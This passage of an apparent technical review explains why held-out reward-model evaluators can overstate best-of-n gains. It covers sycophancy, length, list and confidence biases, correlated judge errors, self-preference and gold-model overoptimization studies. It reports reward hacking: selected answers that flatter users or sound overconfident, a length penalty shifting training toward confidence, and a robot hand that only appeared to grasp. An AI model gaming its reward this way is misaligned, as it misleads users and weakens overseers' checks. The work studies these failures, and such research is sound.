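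Sharma and colleagues also built a harder test from 266 common misconceptions, in which a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. They prompted the language model to agree convincingly, sampled 4,096 answers for each misconception and had different scorers each pick one. Claude 2 then checked whether the chosen answer refuted the misconception. On the most difficult misconceptions, the results were roughly as follows.

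| Selector | Winners that agreed with the misconception |
|---|---|
| Claude 2's reward model | 75% |
| An oracle that always prefers a truthful answer | 25% |

The oracle fails only when the pool contains no truthful answer, so one was available for about 75% of these misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model chose a truthful answer for only 25%, which means it chose an untruthful answer in about two thirds of the cases where a truthful one was available. Selection with this reward model reduced sycophancy across the whole set of misconceptions, but somewhat less than the truth-prompted version did and much less than the oracle did. The test is deliberately severe, because an ordinary assistant isn't instructed to agree.

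### What a similar evaluator would report

Suppose an evaluator learned from the same kind of judgments as the selector. The next table shows four invented answers to a user who stated a misconception. The third column gives the score a reward model would learn from unlimited comparisons by these annotators.

| Answer | True quality | Annotators' average verdict | Selector | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
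| Corrects the user and explains why | 9 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Corrects the user bluntly | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Agrees, fluently and in detail | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Agrees briefly | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The selector picks the fluent answer that agrees with the user. It scores this answer 4 points above a random one, and the evaluator scores it 3 points above, but its true quality is 2 points below. The one-point gap between the two scores comes from errors the models don't share. With unlimited data, both models would match the annotators' average verdict and the gap would disappear, but they would still choose this bad answer and score it 3 points above a random one.

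Here, an evaluator's independence from the selector matters less than what it rewards. Sharma and colleagues' truth-prompted scorer had the same weights as the ordinary one, yet it favored answers that were less sycophantic. A reward model trained with new seeds on the other half of the comparisons would probably have favored much the same answers as the selector. Scoring each winner with and without the truth prompt would test for this bias with little extra compute, though the scorer's other errors would affect both results.

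### Length, lists and confidence

Recent open reward models share some biases and differ on others. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open models. Three come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which uses the same training process on different base models. The others are one from the Allen Institute for AI and an older one from the OpenAssistant project, built on DeBERTa.

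The preference for a confident tone was the most uniform bias across the models. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it began "The answer is" than when it began with an admission of doubt. When the correct answer expressed uncertainty, accuracy in choosing it over an incorrect one fell by an average of 22.6%. If one of these models selected the best-of-n output and another scored it, the evaluator would tend to reward the same unwarranted confidence.

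The researchers tested agreement with the user by adding a suggested answer to the user's message. They used only questions the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion, so any loss of accuracy came from the suggestion.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
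| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |

The three Skywork models differ considerably, so the base model and its size affect how strong the bias is. These rates don't show how often two models fail on the same question. If the last two models failed independently, both would accept the wrong suggestion on about 7% of questions. If the Llama model failed wherever the Qwen model did, the figure would be 24%, and only then would one be a poor check on the other.

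Length is different because the direction of the bias varied between models. Fein and colleagues took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model expand them to about 477 words. The DeBERTa model favored the long versions, as older reward models often do. Several newer models penalized them, sometimes so strongly that they ranked a concise wrong solution above a long correct one. The developers of these newer models had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

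A held-out evaluator can also understate the gain. If the selector favors long answers and the evaluator scores them lower than their quality justifies, the covariance between the selector's score and the evaluator's error can be negative. A held-out gain near zero could then hide a real improvement.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* gives evidence about lists and links the biases to one dataset. It tested four reward models built on Gemma and Llama models of different sizes, all trained on version 0.2 of the Skywork preference data. The researchers rewrote answers to add one feature at a time, such as list formatting, jargon or vague claims, and had three new raters judge each of 100 pairs per feature.

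The reward models amplified the skew in their training labels. They chose list-formatted answers 89.5% of the time and wordier ones 60.1% of the time. In a sample of the training data, annotators had chosen the structured answer in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one had it. Across all five features, a feature's presence correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choices but at −0.12 with the new raters' choices.

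### Two evaluators with a dataset in common

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* shows how hard it can be to find separate evaluators. Its selectors are small scoring layers added to a frozen Gemma 2 model and trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Two outside reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, score the best-of-8 winners. They come from different developers and differ almost ninefold in size.

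Both evaluators' training data was developed from the same dataset, according to their documentation. Yang, Qu and Tan (2024) state in the model card *INF Outcome Reward Model* that they trained the INF model on a dataset derived from Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K-v0.2. They kept its pairs of chosen and rejected answers and had GPT-4o rate how much better each chosen answer was. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the same dataset as the starting point for their own. Both evaluators are also built on Llama 3.1 models.

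The overlap is a small share of the 26 million pairs in the Skywork model's training data. But the developers built that data iteratively, starting with the 80K dataset. Human annotators verified some of the 80K pairs, which became part of a trusted set. The developers then had language models label each new pair, using similar examples from the trusted set as a guide. They trained a reward model on the results and used it to help filter tens of millions of other pairs. A bias in the early human labels could therefore affect far more than 80,000 comparisons.

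The labels may differ, however. Liu and colleagues had people and language models recheck the 80K pairs, while Yang, Qu and Tan added ratings to the existing choices. The two evaluators may have learned opposite preferences for some of the same pairs, which would make their errors less similar.

Both evaluators ranked the study's new labeling method above five alternatives, but they share data and a base model family, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated evaluators. The result may still be right, because all the selectors learned from the same pool of Anthropic comparisons, and a bias that affected every method's winners equally would not change their order. However, a selector trained with a more efficient labeling method could also learn the annotators' biases sooner, and evaluators with similar biases would then score its outputs higher. The documents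 establish that the two evaluators overlap, but not that either one overlaps with the selectors' data.

The 80K dataset combines other public collections, and Skywork lists parts of HelpSteer2, OffsetBias, WildGuard and Magpie as the sources of the first version. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found a tilt toward lists in version 0.2, which was used to train the study's four reward models and also the INF evaluator. The study did not test the INF evaluator, whose additional training on magnitude ratings may have changed the effect.

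Reward models often share a base model or similar training data. Liu and colleagues examined the 20 highest-scoring models on RewardBench, a popular test of reward models, and found that 16 used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had highly similar training data. Someone who picks two evaluators from the top of such a list will often get two closely related models.

### When annotators' taste is the target

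One can object that reward models are supposed to learn what people like. If people like lists, favoring them is not an error in a reward model, and a gain measured by an evaluator with the same preference is real.

The objection is correct if true quality means the choices that these annotators would make under the same conditions. In the invented table, the annotators' average verdict would then be the truth, and the evaluator's gain of 3 would be exactly right. The annotators' choices can be a sensible target for matters of taste, such as the tone of a story, if the annotators resemble the intended users.

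The objection has some force for lists. The reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* disagreed with the majority of new raters on only about 15% of the pairs that tested list formatting, the lowest rate of any feature. Those raters had not labeled the training data, yet they liked lists too. For jargon and vague claims, the models disagreed with the new raters on more than half of the pairs. A shared preference for jargon would therefore be an error even if the only goal were to please people like these raters.

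Rater approval is also the wrong target when raters lack information that would change their minds. Sharma and colleagues asked crowdworkers without internet access to choose between a convincing defense of a misconception and a helpful correction. Five people judged each pair. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. When they chose wrongly, it was because they could not tell which answer was true. They had no opinion of their own to protect, since the false belief was the user's. Someone who asks a factual question presumably wants the true answer, even if a false one is more persuasive.

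A preference that is reasonable in the training data can also be wrong for the best-of-n winners, as in the earlier example of summaries much longer than any in the labeled data. Asking the same annotators to judge the winners would show whether they still like the result.

New annotators can test whether only the original group holds a preference. They are less useful for catching mistakes that most people make, such as common misconceptions. For factual questions, raters need time and sources to check the answers.

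### Removing a known bias from the scorer

Another approach is to remove a bias from a reward model and see whether the results change. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* did this with extra training pairs. The researchers took comparisons in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the answer originally chosen. Average disagreement with the new raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with large improvements for vagueness and jargon but a drop of only 3.4 points for length. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, because the reward models had not favored those features more than people did and the extra training pushed them too far against them.

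Fein and colleagues changed the reward models without retraining them. They averaged each model's internal states for long correct solutions and for short ones, took the difference as a "length" direction, and removed that direction from the state before the model computed its final score. They tested the change in best-of-64 selection. On general instructions, the average strength of the within-prompt correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04 across the five models, and four of them chose better answers according to a length-adjusted win rate. On mathematics problems, the correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, while average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

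The small rise in accuracy suggests that length bias was not the main reason for wrong choices on these problems. The method also failed for sycophancy, because removing the agreement direction could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other harm.

These tests measure the quality of the debiased models' own choices. A held-out evaluation would also benefit from scoring the same winners with both the original and the debiased evaluator. If the gain shrinks sharply once the length direction is removed, much of it depended on length. Some of that length-dependent gain could still be real, since longer answers are sometimes better.

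Correcting for one bias can increase another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two evaluators in the active-learning study. When they added a length penalty, the answers became shorter but overconfident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy had stayed at their original levels. Both length and confidence could raise the score, so when length was penalized, training increased confidence instead. Best-of-n can produce the same kind of shift, though probably a smaller one.

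Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a fixed set of test answers can't rule this out. A successful correction, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can all produce the same scores on that set, even if the researcher knows the true quality of every answer. The difference appears only in the answers that optimization favors. None of the 30 published methods they reviewed came with the evidence needed to tell these outcomes apart. They recommend testing each correction on the outputs of at least two language models after best-of-n or further training, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

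## Evaluators built on other developers' models

An evaluator from another company usually differs from the selector in its base model, preference labels and training method. An evaluator trained with a new seed or on the other half of the dataset differs much less. Even the PaLM-2 judge in the seed experiments came from the same company as the selectors. But developers train on much of the same web text, so their models may have learned the same mistakes. Most of the evidence for shared mistakes comes from language models that answer questions or compare answers, rather than from reward models.

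### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a HuggingFace leaderboard, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

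| | HuggingFace | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement if models chose among wrong answers at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Actual agreement, average over pairs | 42.3% | 60% |
| Pairs that agreed more than random choice would | 100% | 97.5% |

They then used a regression to find which pairs agreed most. On HuggingFace, two models of average accuracy from different companies and with different architectures gave the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions both got wrong. Sharing a company raised that rate by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. By this estimate, using models that differ in both removes only about a third of the agreement beyond chance.

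When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they were about 13.5 points more likely to give the same answer if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 2.2 points more likely if they came from the same company. Picking the most accurate selector and evaluator available will therefore tend to produce a pair with similar errors. Company names can also be a poor guide to a model's origins. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

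Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that the mistakes of more capable models are more alike. Their similarity measure, CAPA, uses the probabilities that models give to each option. Observed agreement, c_obs, is the chance that two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. Expected agreement, c_exp, is the same chance for two independent models that are equally good at finding the correct option and spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong ones. Then

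CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

For example, if two models each give the correct one of four options an average probability of 0.7, their expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3/3 = 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.64, their CAPA is 0.12/0.48 = 0.25. CAPA would be 0 for independent models and 1 for identical models that are fully confident.

### How many votes a panel is worth

A researcher who distrusts a single outside evaluator might average several. If J evaluators have errors of equal variance with an average pairwise correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as that of

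J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent evaluators. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority verdict of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average error correlation on 1,000 items was 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

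The result was similar for preference pairs, a task closer to reward modeling. On pairs from RewardBench, Kohli's nine judges had an error correlation of 0.44 and were equivalent to 1.99 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2. Each was 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. When one model was wrong, a given other model was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times the rate for independent judges.

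Using a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper type of judge, from two vendors. The two types made correlated errors, and the language models made nearly all of the confident errors that one decision model made. Shared training is one possible reason. Another is that the human raters followed unwritten conventions, which would make every judge that didn't apply them look wrong on the same items.

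The effective number measures a panel's precision, but averaging evaluators doesn't remove the errors they share with the selector. If the selector and all nine evaluators had pairwise error correlations of 0.39, the shared-error model implies that 39% of the selector's overstatement would remain whether the panel had one evaluator or nine. A panel with an effective number of only 1.4 would still give an unbiased estimate of the gain if its members shared errors with each other but not with the selector.

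### A different model or a different company

Correlations between models from different families are often lower than those between copies of one model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured both with four small open models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The table compares its result with figures from the two studies of judges.

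| Study | Closer pair | More distant pair | Error correlation, closer | Error correlation, more distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | Repeated runs of one model | Models from different families | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small models | One model trained with two seeds | Different models | 0.36–0.39 | 0.24 |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | Two models from one company | Models from different companies | 0.44 | 0.39 |
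| Kohli, preference pairs | Two models from one company | Models from different companies | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | Two Gemini models | Models from different companies | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Replacing a near-copy with a different model lowers the correlation by more than a third. Replacing a different model from the same company with one from another company lowers it much less, or not at all. The same-company figures each come from two or three pairs of models, so the small differences in the last three rows are uncertain. The safest conclusion is that an evaluator should at least be a different model from the selector, and that choosing one from another company adds little further benefit.

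Begin and colleagues also found that preference training made copies of a model more alike, raising the error correlation between runs of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model from 0.56 to 0.80. Hossain and colleagues gave judges built on three different open models a short round of preference training and found no increase. The two results are compatible, because this training could make each model more consistent with itself without making different models more alike.

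In Hossain and colleagues' study, errors were most independent between models of very different ability. On RewardBench 2, the errors of leading models and small open ones had an average correlation of only 0.07. The gap in accuracy explains some of this, because two judges with error rates of 11% and 34%, the averages for these groups, can't have an error correlation above about 0.5. But 0.07 is far below that limit, so a small model may share fewer errors with a strong selector than another strong model would. However, the small models were right only 66% of the time on average, so a small model may miss much of a real gain.

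Model families can also have different strengths. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model were better at judging mathematics than ones built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. A Qwen-based evaluator might therefore detect mathematical errors in outputs that a Llama-based selector scores highly, but it could be much weaker at checking factual claims.

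### The dispute over what independent models would do

Any claim that models agree too much needs a baseline for how much independent models would agree. The baselines of Kim and colleagues and of Goel and colleagues take accuracy into account but treat all questions as equally hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that this can create apparent dependence. If two models succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, their errors will coincide even if neither has anything to do with the other. (Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.)

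Jo and colleagues reanalyzed data from both leaderboards with a model from educational testing. It gives the probability that language model j is right on item i as

Φ(a_i·θ_j + d_i),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, θ_j is the model's ability, d_i is how easy the item is, and a_i is how strongly success depends on ability. They then calculated how correlated the models' errors were beyond what these quantities predict. On HELM, most of the excess correlation vanished, and some of it became slightly negative. On HuggingFace it shrank but did not disappear. There, the models formed clusters that matched their developers and families better than any specialization by subject, so Jo and colleagues conclude that some real dependence exists.

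The correction can hide shared errors because it estimates difficulty from the same models whose agreement it is meant to explain. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, the excess correlation fell to the level of noise, because any question that all those models missed was rated as hard. The correlation returned when they added other companies' models. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

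Results in studies of judges also depend on who defines difficulty. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.465 across six leading models on RewardBench 2. Adjusting for difficulty as measured by small open models barely changed it (0.467), but using the other leading models to measure difficulty reduced it to 0.28. Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed about them and found that this kind of difficulty alone would have produced a correlation of only 0.06, compared with the observed 0.391.

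Correlated forecasting errors can overstate how much models share the same misjudgments, because chance in the outcomes also correlates their errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The three pairs of models had error correlations of 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. Some correlation is expected from chance, since two sensible forecasters who both give 30% to an event that then happens will both have an error of −0.7. The site's human forecasters had a mean squared error of 0.084, and the models had 0.16 to 0.18. If the humans' remaining error was pure chance, chance alone would give two of these models an error correlation of about 0.5. The observed correlations are higher,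 which suggests some shared misjudgment, but much less than they would suggest without that baseline.

For a held-out evaluator, the effect of shared errors on the measured gain matters more than their cause. In an invented example, every prompt has one correct and one wrong answer, and the selector and evaluator each pick one. The two models are equally accurate, and their picks are independent given the prompt's difficulty. The held-out gain is how often the evaluator picks the same answer as the selector, minus the 50% expected if the selector picked at random. The true gain is how often the selector's pick is correct, minus 50%.

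| How often each model prefers the correct answer | Error correlation | Held-out gain, in points | True gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time on every prompt | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 90% on half the prompts, 50% on the rest | 0.19 | 16 | 20 |
| 90% on half the prompts, 30% on the rest | 0.38 | 20 | 10 |

A perfect correction for difficulty would reduce all three correlations to zero, but with the prompts in the last row, the evaluator's estimate of the gain is twice the true value. The overestimate comes from prompts whose wrong answer looks better than the correct one, because both models tend to prefer the wrong answer. Prompts on which the models can only guess don't cause it, because the evaluator favors a wrong pick only half the time.

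Jo and colleagues treat each answer option as a separate item, so their baseline also accounts for some wrong answers being popular. This adjustment suits the question of whether developers' methods have made their models unusually alike, but it is wrong for estimating how much a held-out score is inflated, because popular wrong answers inflate the score when the selector picks them and the evaluator also rates them highly. The adjustment still helps in choosing a remedy. If nearly every model picks the same wrong answers, a new evaluator from another developer won't help, and the researcher needs an answer key or well-informed human judges.

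### Evaluators that favor the generator

An evaluator can also be related to the generator, the language model that wrote the answers. Researchers call it self-preference when a judge rates its own answers too highly, and the effect can extend to answers from related models.

A constant preference of this kind cancels out of a held-out gain, because the random answer and the winner both receive it. It has its full effect when researchers compare one language model's best-of-n winners with another model's answers. It can also inflate the gain if some of the n answers fit the favored style better than others and the selector favors that style too.

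Fein and colleagues measured this sensitivity in their five reward models. They calculated how probable each of 4,800 answers was under ten language models, compared each probability with the typical value for the other models, and correlated the result with the rewards. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but every reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4, scoring a particular language model's style either higher or lower. If the selector's and evaluator's scores both had a correlation of 0.3 with a style unrelated to quality, that style would add 0.3 × 0.3 × 1.77, or 0.16 standard deviations, to the held-out gain at n = 16. With correlations of 0.1, it would add about 0.02. These figures are rough because the study pooled answers to different prompts, but they suggest that style is usually a minor source of inflation.

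Goel and colleagues found a stronger effect when judges marked answers as correct or incorrect. Nine judges marked 39 language models' free-text answers to difficult questions without access to the solutions. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Across the judges, the correlation between a model's marks and its CAPA similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. Models more similar to the judge also tend to be more accurate, and the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 when accuracy was held constant.

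Shared mistakes alone could lead judges to favor similar models, even without a preference for a familiar style, because a judge that relies on its own knowledge will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises another objection to studies of self-preference. On hard questions, an uncertain judge may choose its own wrong answer at random. The paper therefore replaces the judge's wrong answer with one from a different model and checks whether the judge chooses it as often. It finds that uncertainty inflates reported self-preference.

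However, familiarity doesn't fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' own answers with others that were equally predictable to them. Among the most predictable answers, the self-preference ratio, which would be 1 without bias, was 1.48 on a programming benchmark but only 1.03 on a medical one.

Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing evaluators unrelated to the generator, and best-of-n gives them some freedom to choose unrelated selectors too. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from one Tulu 3 model. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the results. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, high-scoring reward models often gave poor results if they came from a different lineage than the language model being trained.

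### From fixed questions to selected answers

These studies mostly measured correlations on fixed questions or fixed pairs of answers, whereas best-of-n winners are chosen because a particular selector scored them highly. In Bhatnagar's image experiment, the vision-language evaluator accepted incorrect images far more often when a similar model had selected them than when they came from the model trained by reinforcement learning. An error correlation measured on ordinary answers could therefore understate the correlation on winners.

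A judge's errors could also make the gain from best-of-n look too small. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, because the judge marked shared mistakes as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because the judge marked their correct answers wrong where its own were mistaken. If best-of-n raises accuracy, such a judge could overrate random answers more than winners. Data from unselected answers can't show whether this effect or the concentration of shared mistakes among winners is larger.

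Marking each judgment right or wrong also discards the size of the errors. If a selector overrates one bad answer by six points and another by half a point, the larger error is far more likely to decide which answer wins. Two models from different developers could disagree on many close comparisons and still give the same few bad answers very high scores. Measuring this overlap requires both models' scores for best-of-n winners of known quality.

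## Testing the evaluator against known answers, human ratings and a simulated truth

Finding out how much of a held-out gain is real requires an anchor, which is an outside measure of the answers' quality, such as an answer key or human ratings. Reward model scores alone cannot show this, however many there are.

### Why the scores are not enough

The proof by Afrin and Shihab takes two lines. Write judge j's score for an answer as q + b_j + e_j, where q is true quality, b_j is a constant that the judge adds to every answer to the prompt, and e_j is an error that differs from answer to answer. Pick any quantity h that varies among the answers and averages zero. Then

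(q + h) + b_j + (e_j − h) = q + b_j + e_j.

If the answers had quality q + h instead of q, and each judge j had error e_j − h instead of e_j, the judges' scores would be the same, and so would their disagreements.

The selector and the evaluator with similar errors gave the scores below to the invented answers from the first section. Three different sets of true qualities fit these scores equally well, so the scores alone don't determine how good the answers are.

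| Answer | Selector | Evaluator | Possible truth 1 | Possible truth 2 | Possible truth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 11 | 7 | 11 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| C | −2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The selector picks A, and the held-out gain is 6. The true gain is 2 in the first case, 6 in the second and −4 in the third. More judges or prompts would only add scores that h leaves unchanged. An assumption about the errors, such as that one judge shares no errors with the others, can narrow the possibilities, but we cannot confirm it from the scores.

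### How noise in the anchor imitates shared error

Most anchors are imperfect. Suppose a human rating equals V + ε, where V is true quality and ε is the rater's random error. In the notation of the shared-error model, subtracting this rating from both models' scores leaves C + U₁ − ε for the selector and C + U₂ − ε for the evaluator. Both differences contain −ε, so the rater's error looks like an error that the models share.

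In the worked example, the shared error has variance 0.2 and each private error has variance 0.3, so the true residual correlation is 0.4. A rating error with variance 0.5 raises the estimated covariance from 0.2 to 0.7 and each estimated error variance from 0.5 to 1, so the estimated correlation is 0.7.

Using two anchor ratings with independent errors removes this artefact. The researcher subtracts the first rating from the selector's score and the second from the evaluator's, which leaves C + U₁ − ε₁ and C + U₂ − ε₂. Only C appears in both, so their covariance is 0.2, the correct value. To estimate the variance of one model's error, the researcher subtracts each rating separately from that model's score and takes the covariance of the two differences, which is 0.5. The estimated correlation is then 0.4 again.

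Afrin and Shihab confirmed this in a simulation of four judges whose average error had a variance of 0.625. As they raised the variance of the anchor noise from 0 to 1, the estimate from one anchor rose from 0.621 to 1.626, while the estimate from two anchors stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

The method depends on the anchors making independent errors. If two raters follow the same instructions and both favor confident answers, they share an error that stays in the estimate. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact check of the answer and a held-out judge.

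Automated judges often agree more with each other than with human labels, but anchor noise also makes this pattern harder to interpret. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports it for its two kinds of judge on criteria with graded scales. Shared error would produce this pattern, but so would careless labeling, because two accurate judges with independent errors can agree with each other more than either does with a careless rater. The study also tested cascades, in which one judge passes its uncertain verdicts to another. Even with ideal thresholds for passing a verdict on, cascades scored at most 2.7 points higher than the best single judge, because the second judge was mostly wrong in the same places as the first. A second set of labels from other raters would help tell shared error from careless labeling.

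### An audit of real judges

Afrin and Shihab then measured the errors of real reward models. In one test, a panel of four models from three families scored up to 32 answers per prompt, and a Llama-based reward model outside the panel served as the anchor. The four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones (1.56 with one generator and 1.49 with another). With the first generator, using four judges instead of one reduced the overstatement of the winner's quality from 1.19 to 0.80. The loss compared with the best available answer fell only from 1.80 to 1.62.

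Because this test used a single learned anchor, the estimate of 1.5 judges could be too low or too high. If the anchor's random error had a variance of 0.5 on the study's scale, the panel would be worth about 2.0 judges with the first generator. If the anchor shared errors with the panel, subtracting its scores would hide part of the shared error, and the panel would be worth less than 1.5 judges.

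Another test compared two anchors, reward models built on Llama and Mistral, on sets of eight answers. On school mathematics problems from GSM8K, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42. When a set contained a correct answer, the anchors ranked a correct one first 73% and 66% of the time. On open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21, so they tended to rank the answers in opposite orders. The estimated loss from imperfect selection on those prompts was 4.0 with one anchor and 7.3 with the other. An extra reward model is therefore a poor substitute for human raters on such prompts. The two anchors could also share errors, so this test does not show that the two-anchor method works on real data, and the evidence that it works comes only from the simulation.

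The audit also tried to produce a guarantee, which is an upper limit on how far a winner's score can exceed its quality, with a stated probability of being right. The calculation assumes that scores stay within a fixed range but makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. It used GSM8K's answer key as one anchor, a reward model as the other, and two answers to each of 80 problems. The estimated variance of the error was small, with a median of 0.017. To this the method must add an allowance for having only m pairs of answers:

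4·√(log(1/0.025) / (2m)).

For m = 80 the allowance is 0.61, about 36 times the estimate. In all 855 combinations of panel, scoring rule and number of answers, the resulting limit was the largest error the scale permits, so the guarantee was valid but uninformative. The allowance is inversely proportional to the square root of m, so it would take about 100,000 pairs to bring it down to 0.017, the size of the estimate.

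The guarantee requires that many ratings because it must hold for individual winners under any error distribution within the range. Estimating the average overstatement takes far fewer.

### A reward model in the role of the truth

Researchers can avoid the cost of human ratings by simulating the truth. Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. The proxy models then acted as selectors, and the gold score served as true quality.

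With d as the square root of the KL divergence, their two-term curve for best-of-n is

gold gain = d·(α − β·d).

The coefficient α is the initial slope, and β describes how quickly overoptimization sets in. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and β was smaller for larger proxies. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from selection than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

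The formula implies that overoptimization in best-of-n is easy to overlook. If the gain peaks at n = 256, then at n = 1,000 it is still 98% of its peak value, and at n = 60,000 it is 77%, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. A researcher comparing n = 256 with n = 1,000 would need a very precise measurement to notice that the answers had started to get worse.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment in September 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how the gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and no method of selection can gain more than

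σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. When K is the smaller term, stronger selection can still help. Once K exceeds the other term, only more data can.

They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found the highest average gold gain that each one reached at any n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxies, with 0.6 billion parameters, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, while a line in √M explained 80.3%. A line in log M did almost as well as the first (99.0%), so the exact form is uncertain, but growth is clearly slow. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%. (The researchers found each peak on the same 128 prompts that they used to measure it, so the peaks are probably slightly too high, for the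 same reason that a selector overrates its winner.)

### What the simulation leaves out

These experiments cannot measure annotator bias, because the simulation treats the gold model's score as the truth. If people overrate long answers, a gold model trained on their choices learns a bonus for length. A proxy that copies this bonus matches the gold score, so the simulation counts none of the bias as error.

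Gao and colleagues illustrate this gap with an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand trained with human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball.

Adding noise to the labels does not close the gap. Aouad and colleagues repeated part of their study with random labeling, which changed 33.6% of the labels, and the same curve still fit well. But labels were most likely to change where the gold model rated two answers almost equally, and the changes favored no particular feature, so they acted as random noise rather than a shared bias.

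The gold model and the proxies may also share quirks from pretraining, which the simulation counts as quality. This is a greater concern in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where all the reward models were built on GPT-3, than in Aouad and colleagues', where the gold model is from the Llama family and the proxies are from the Qwen family.

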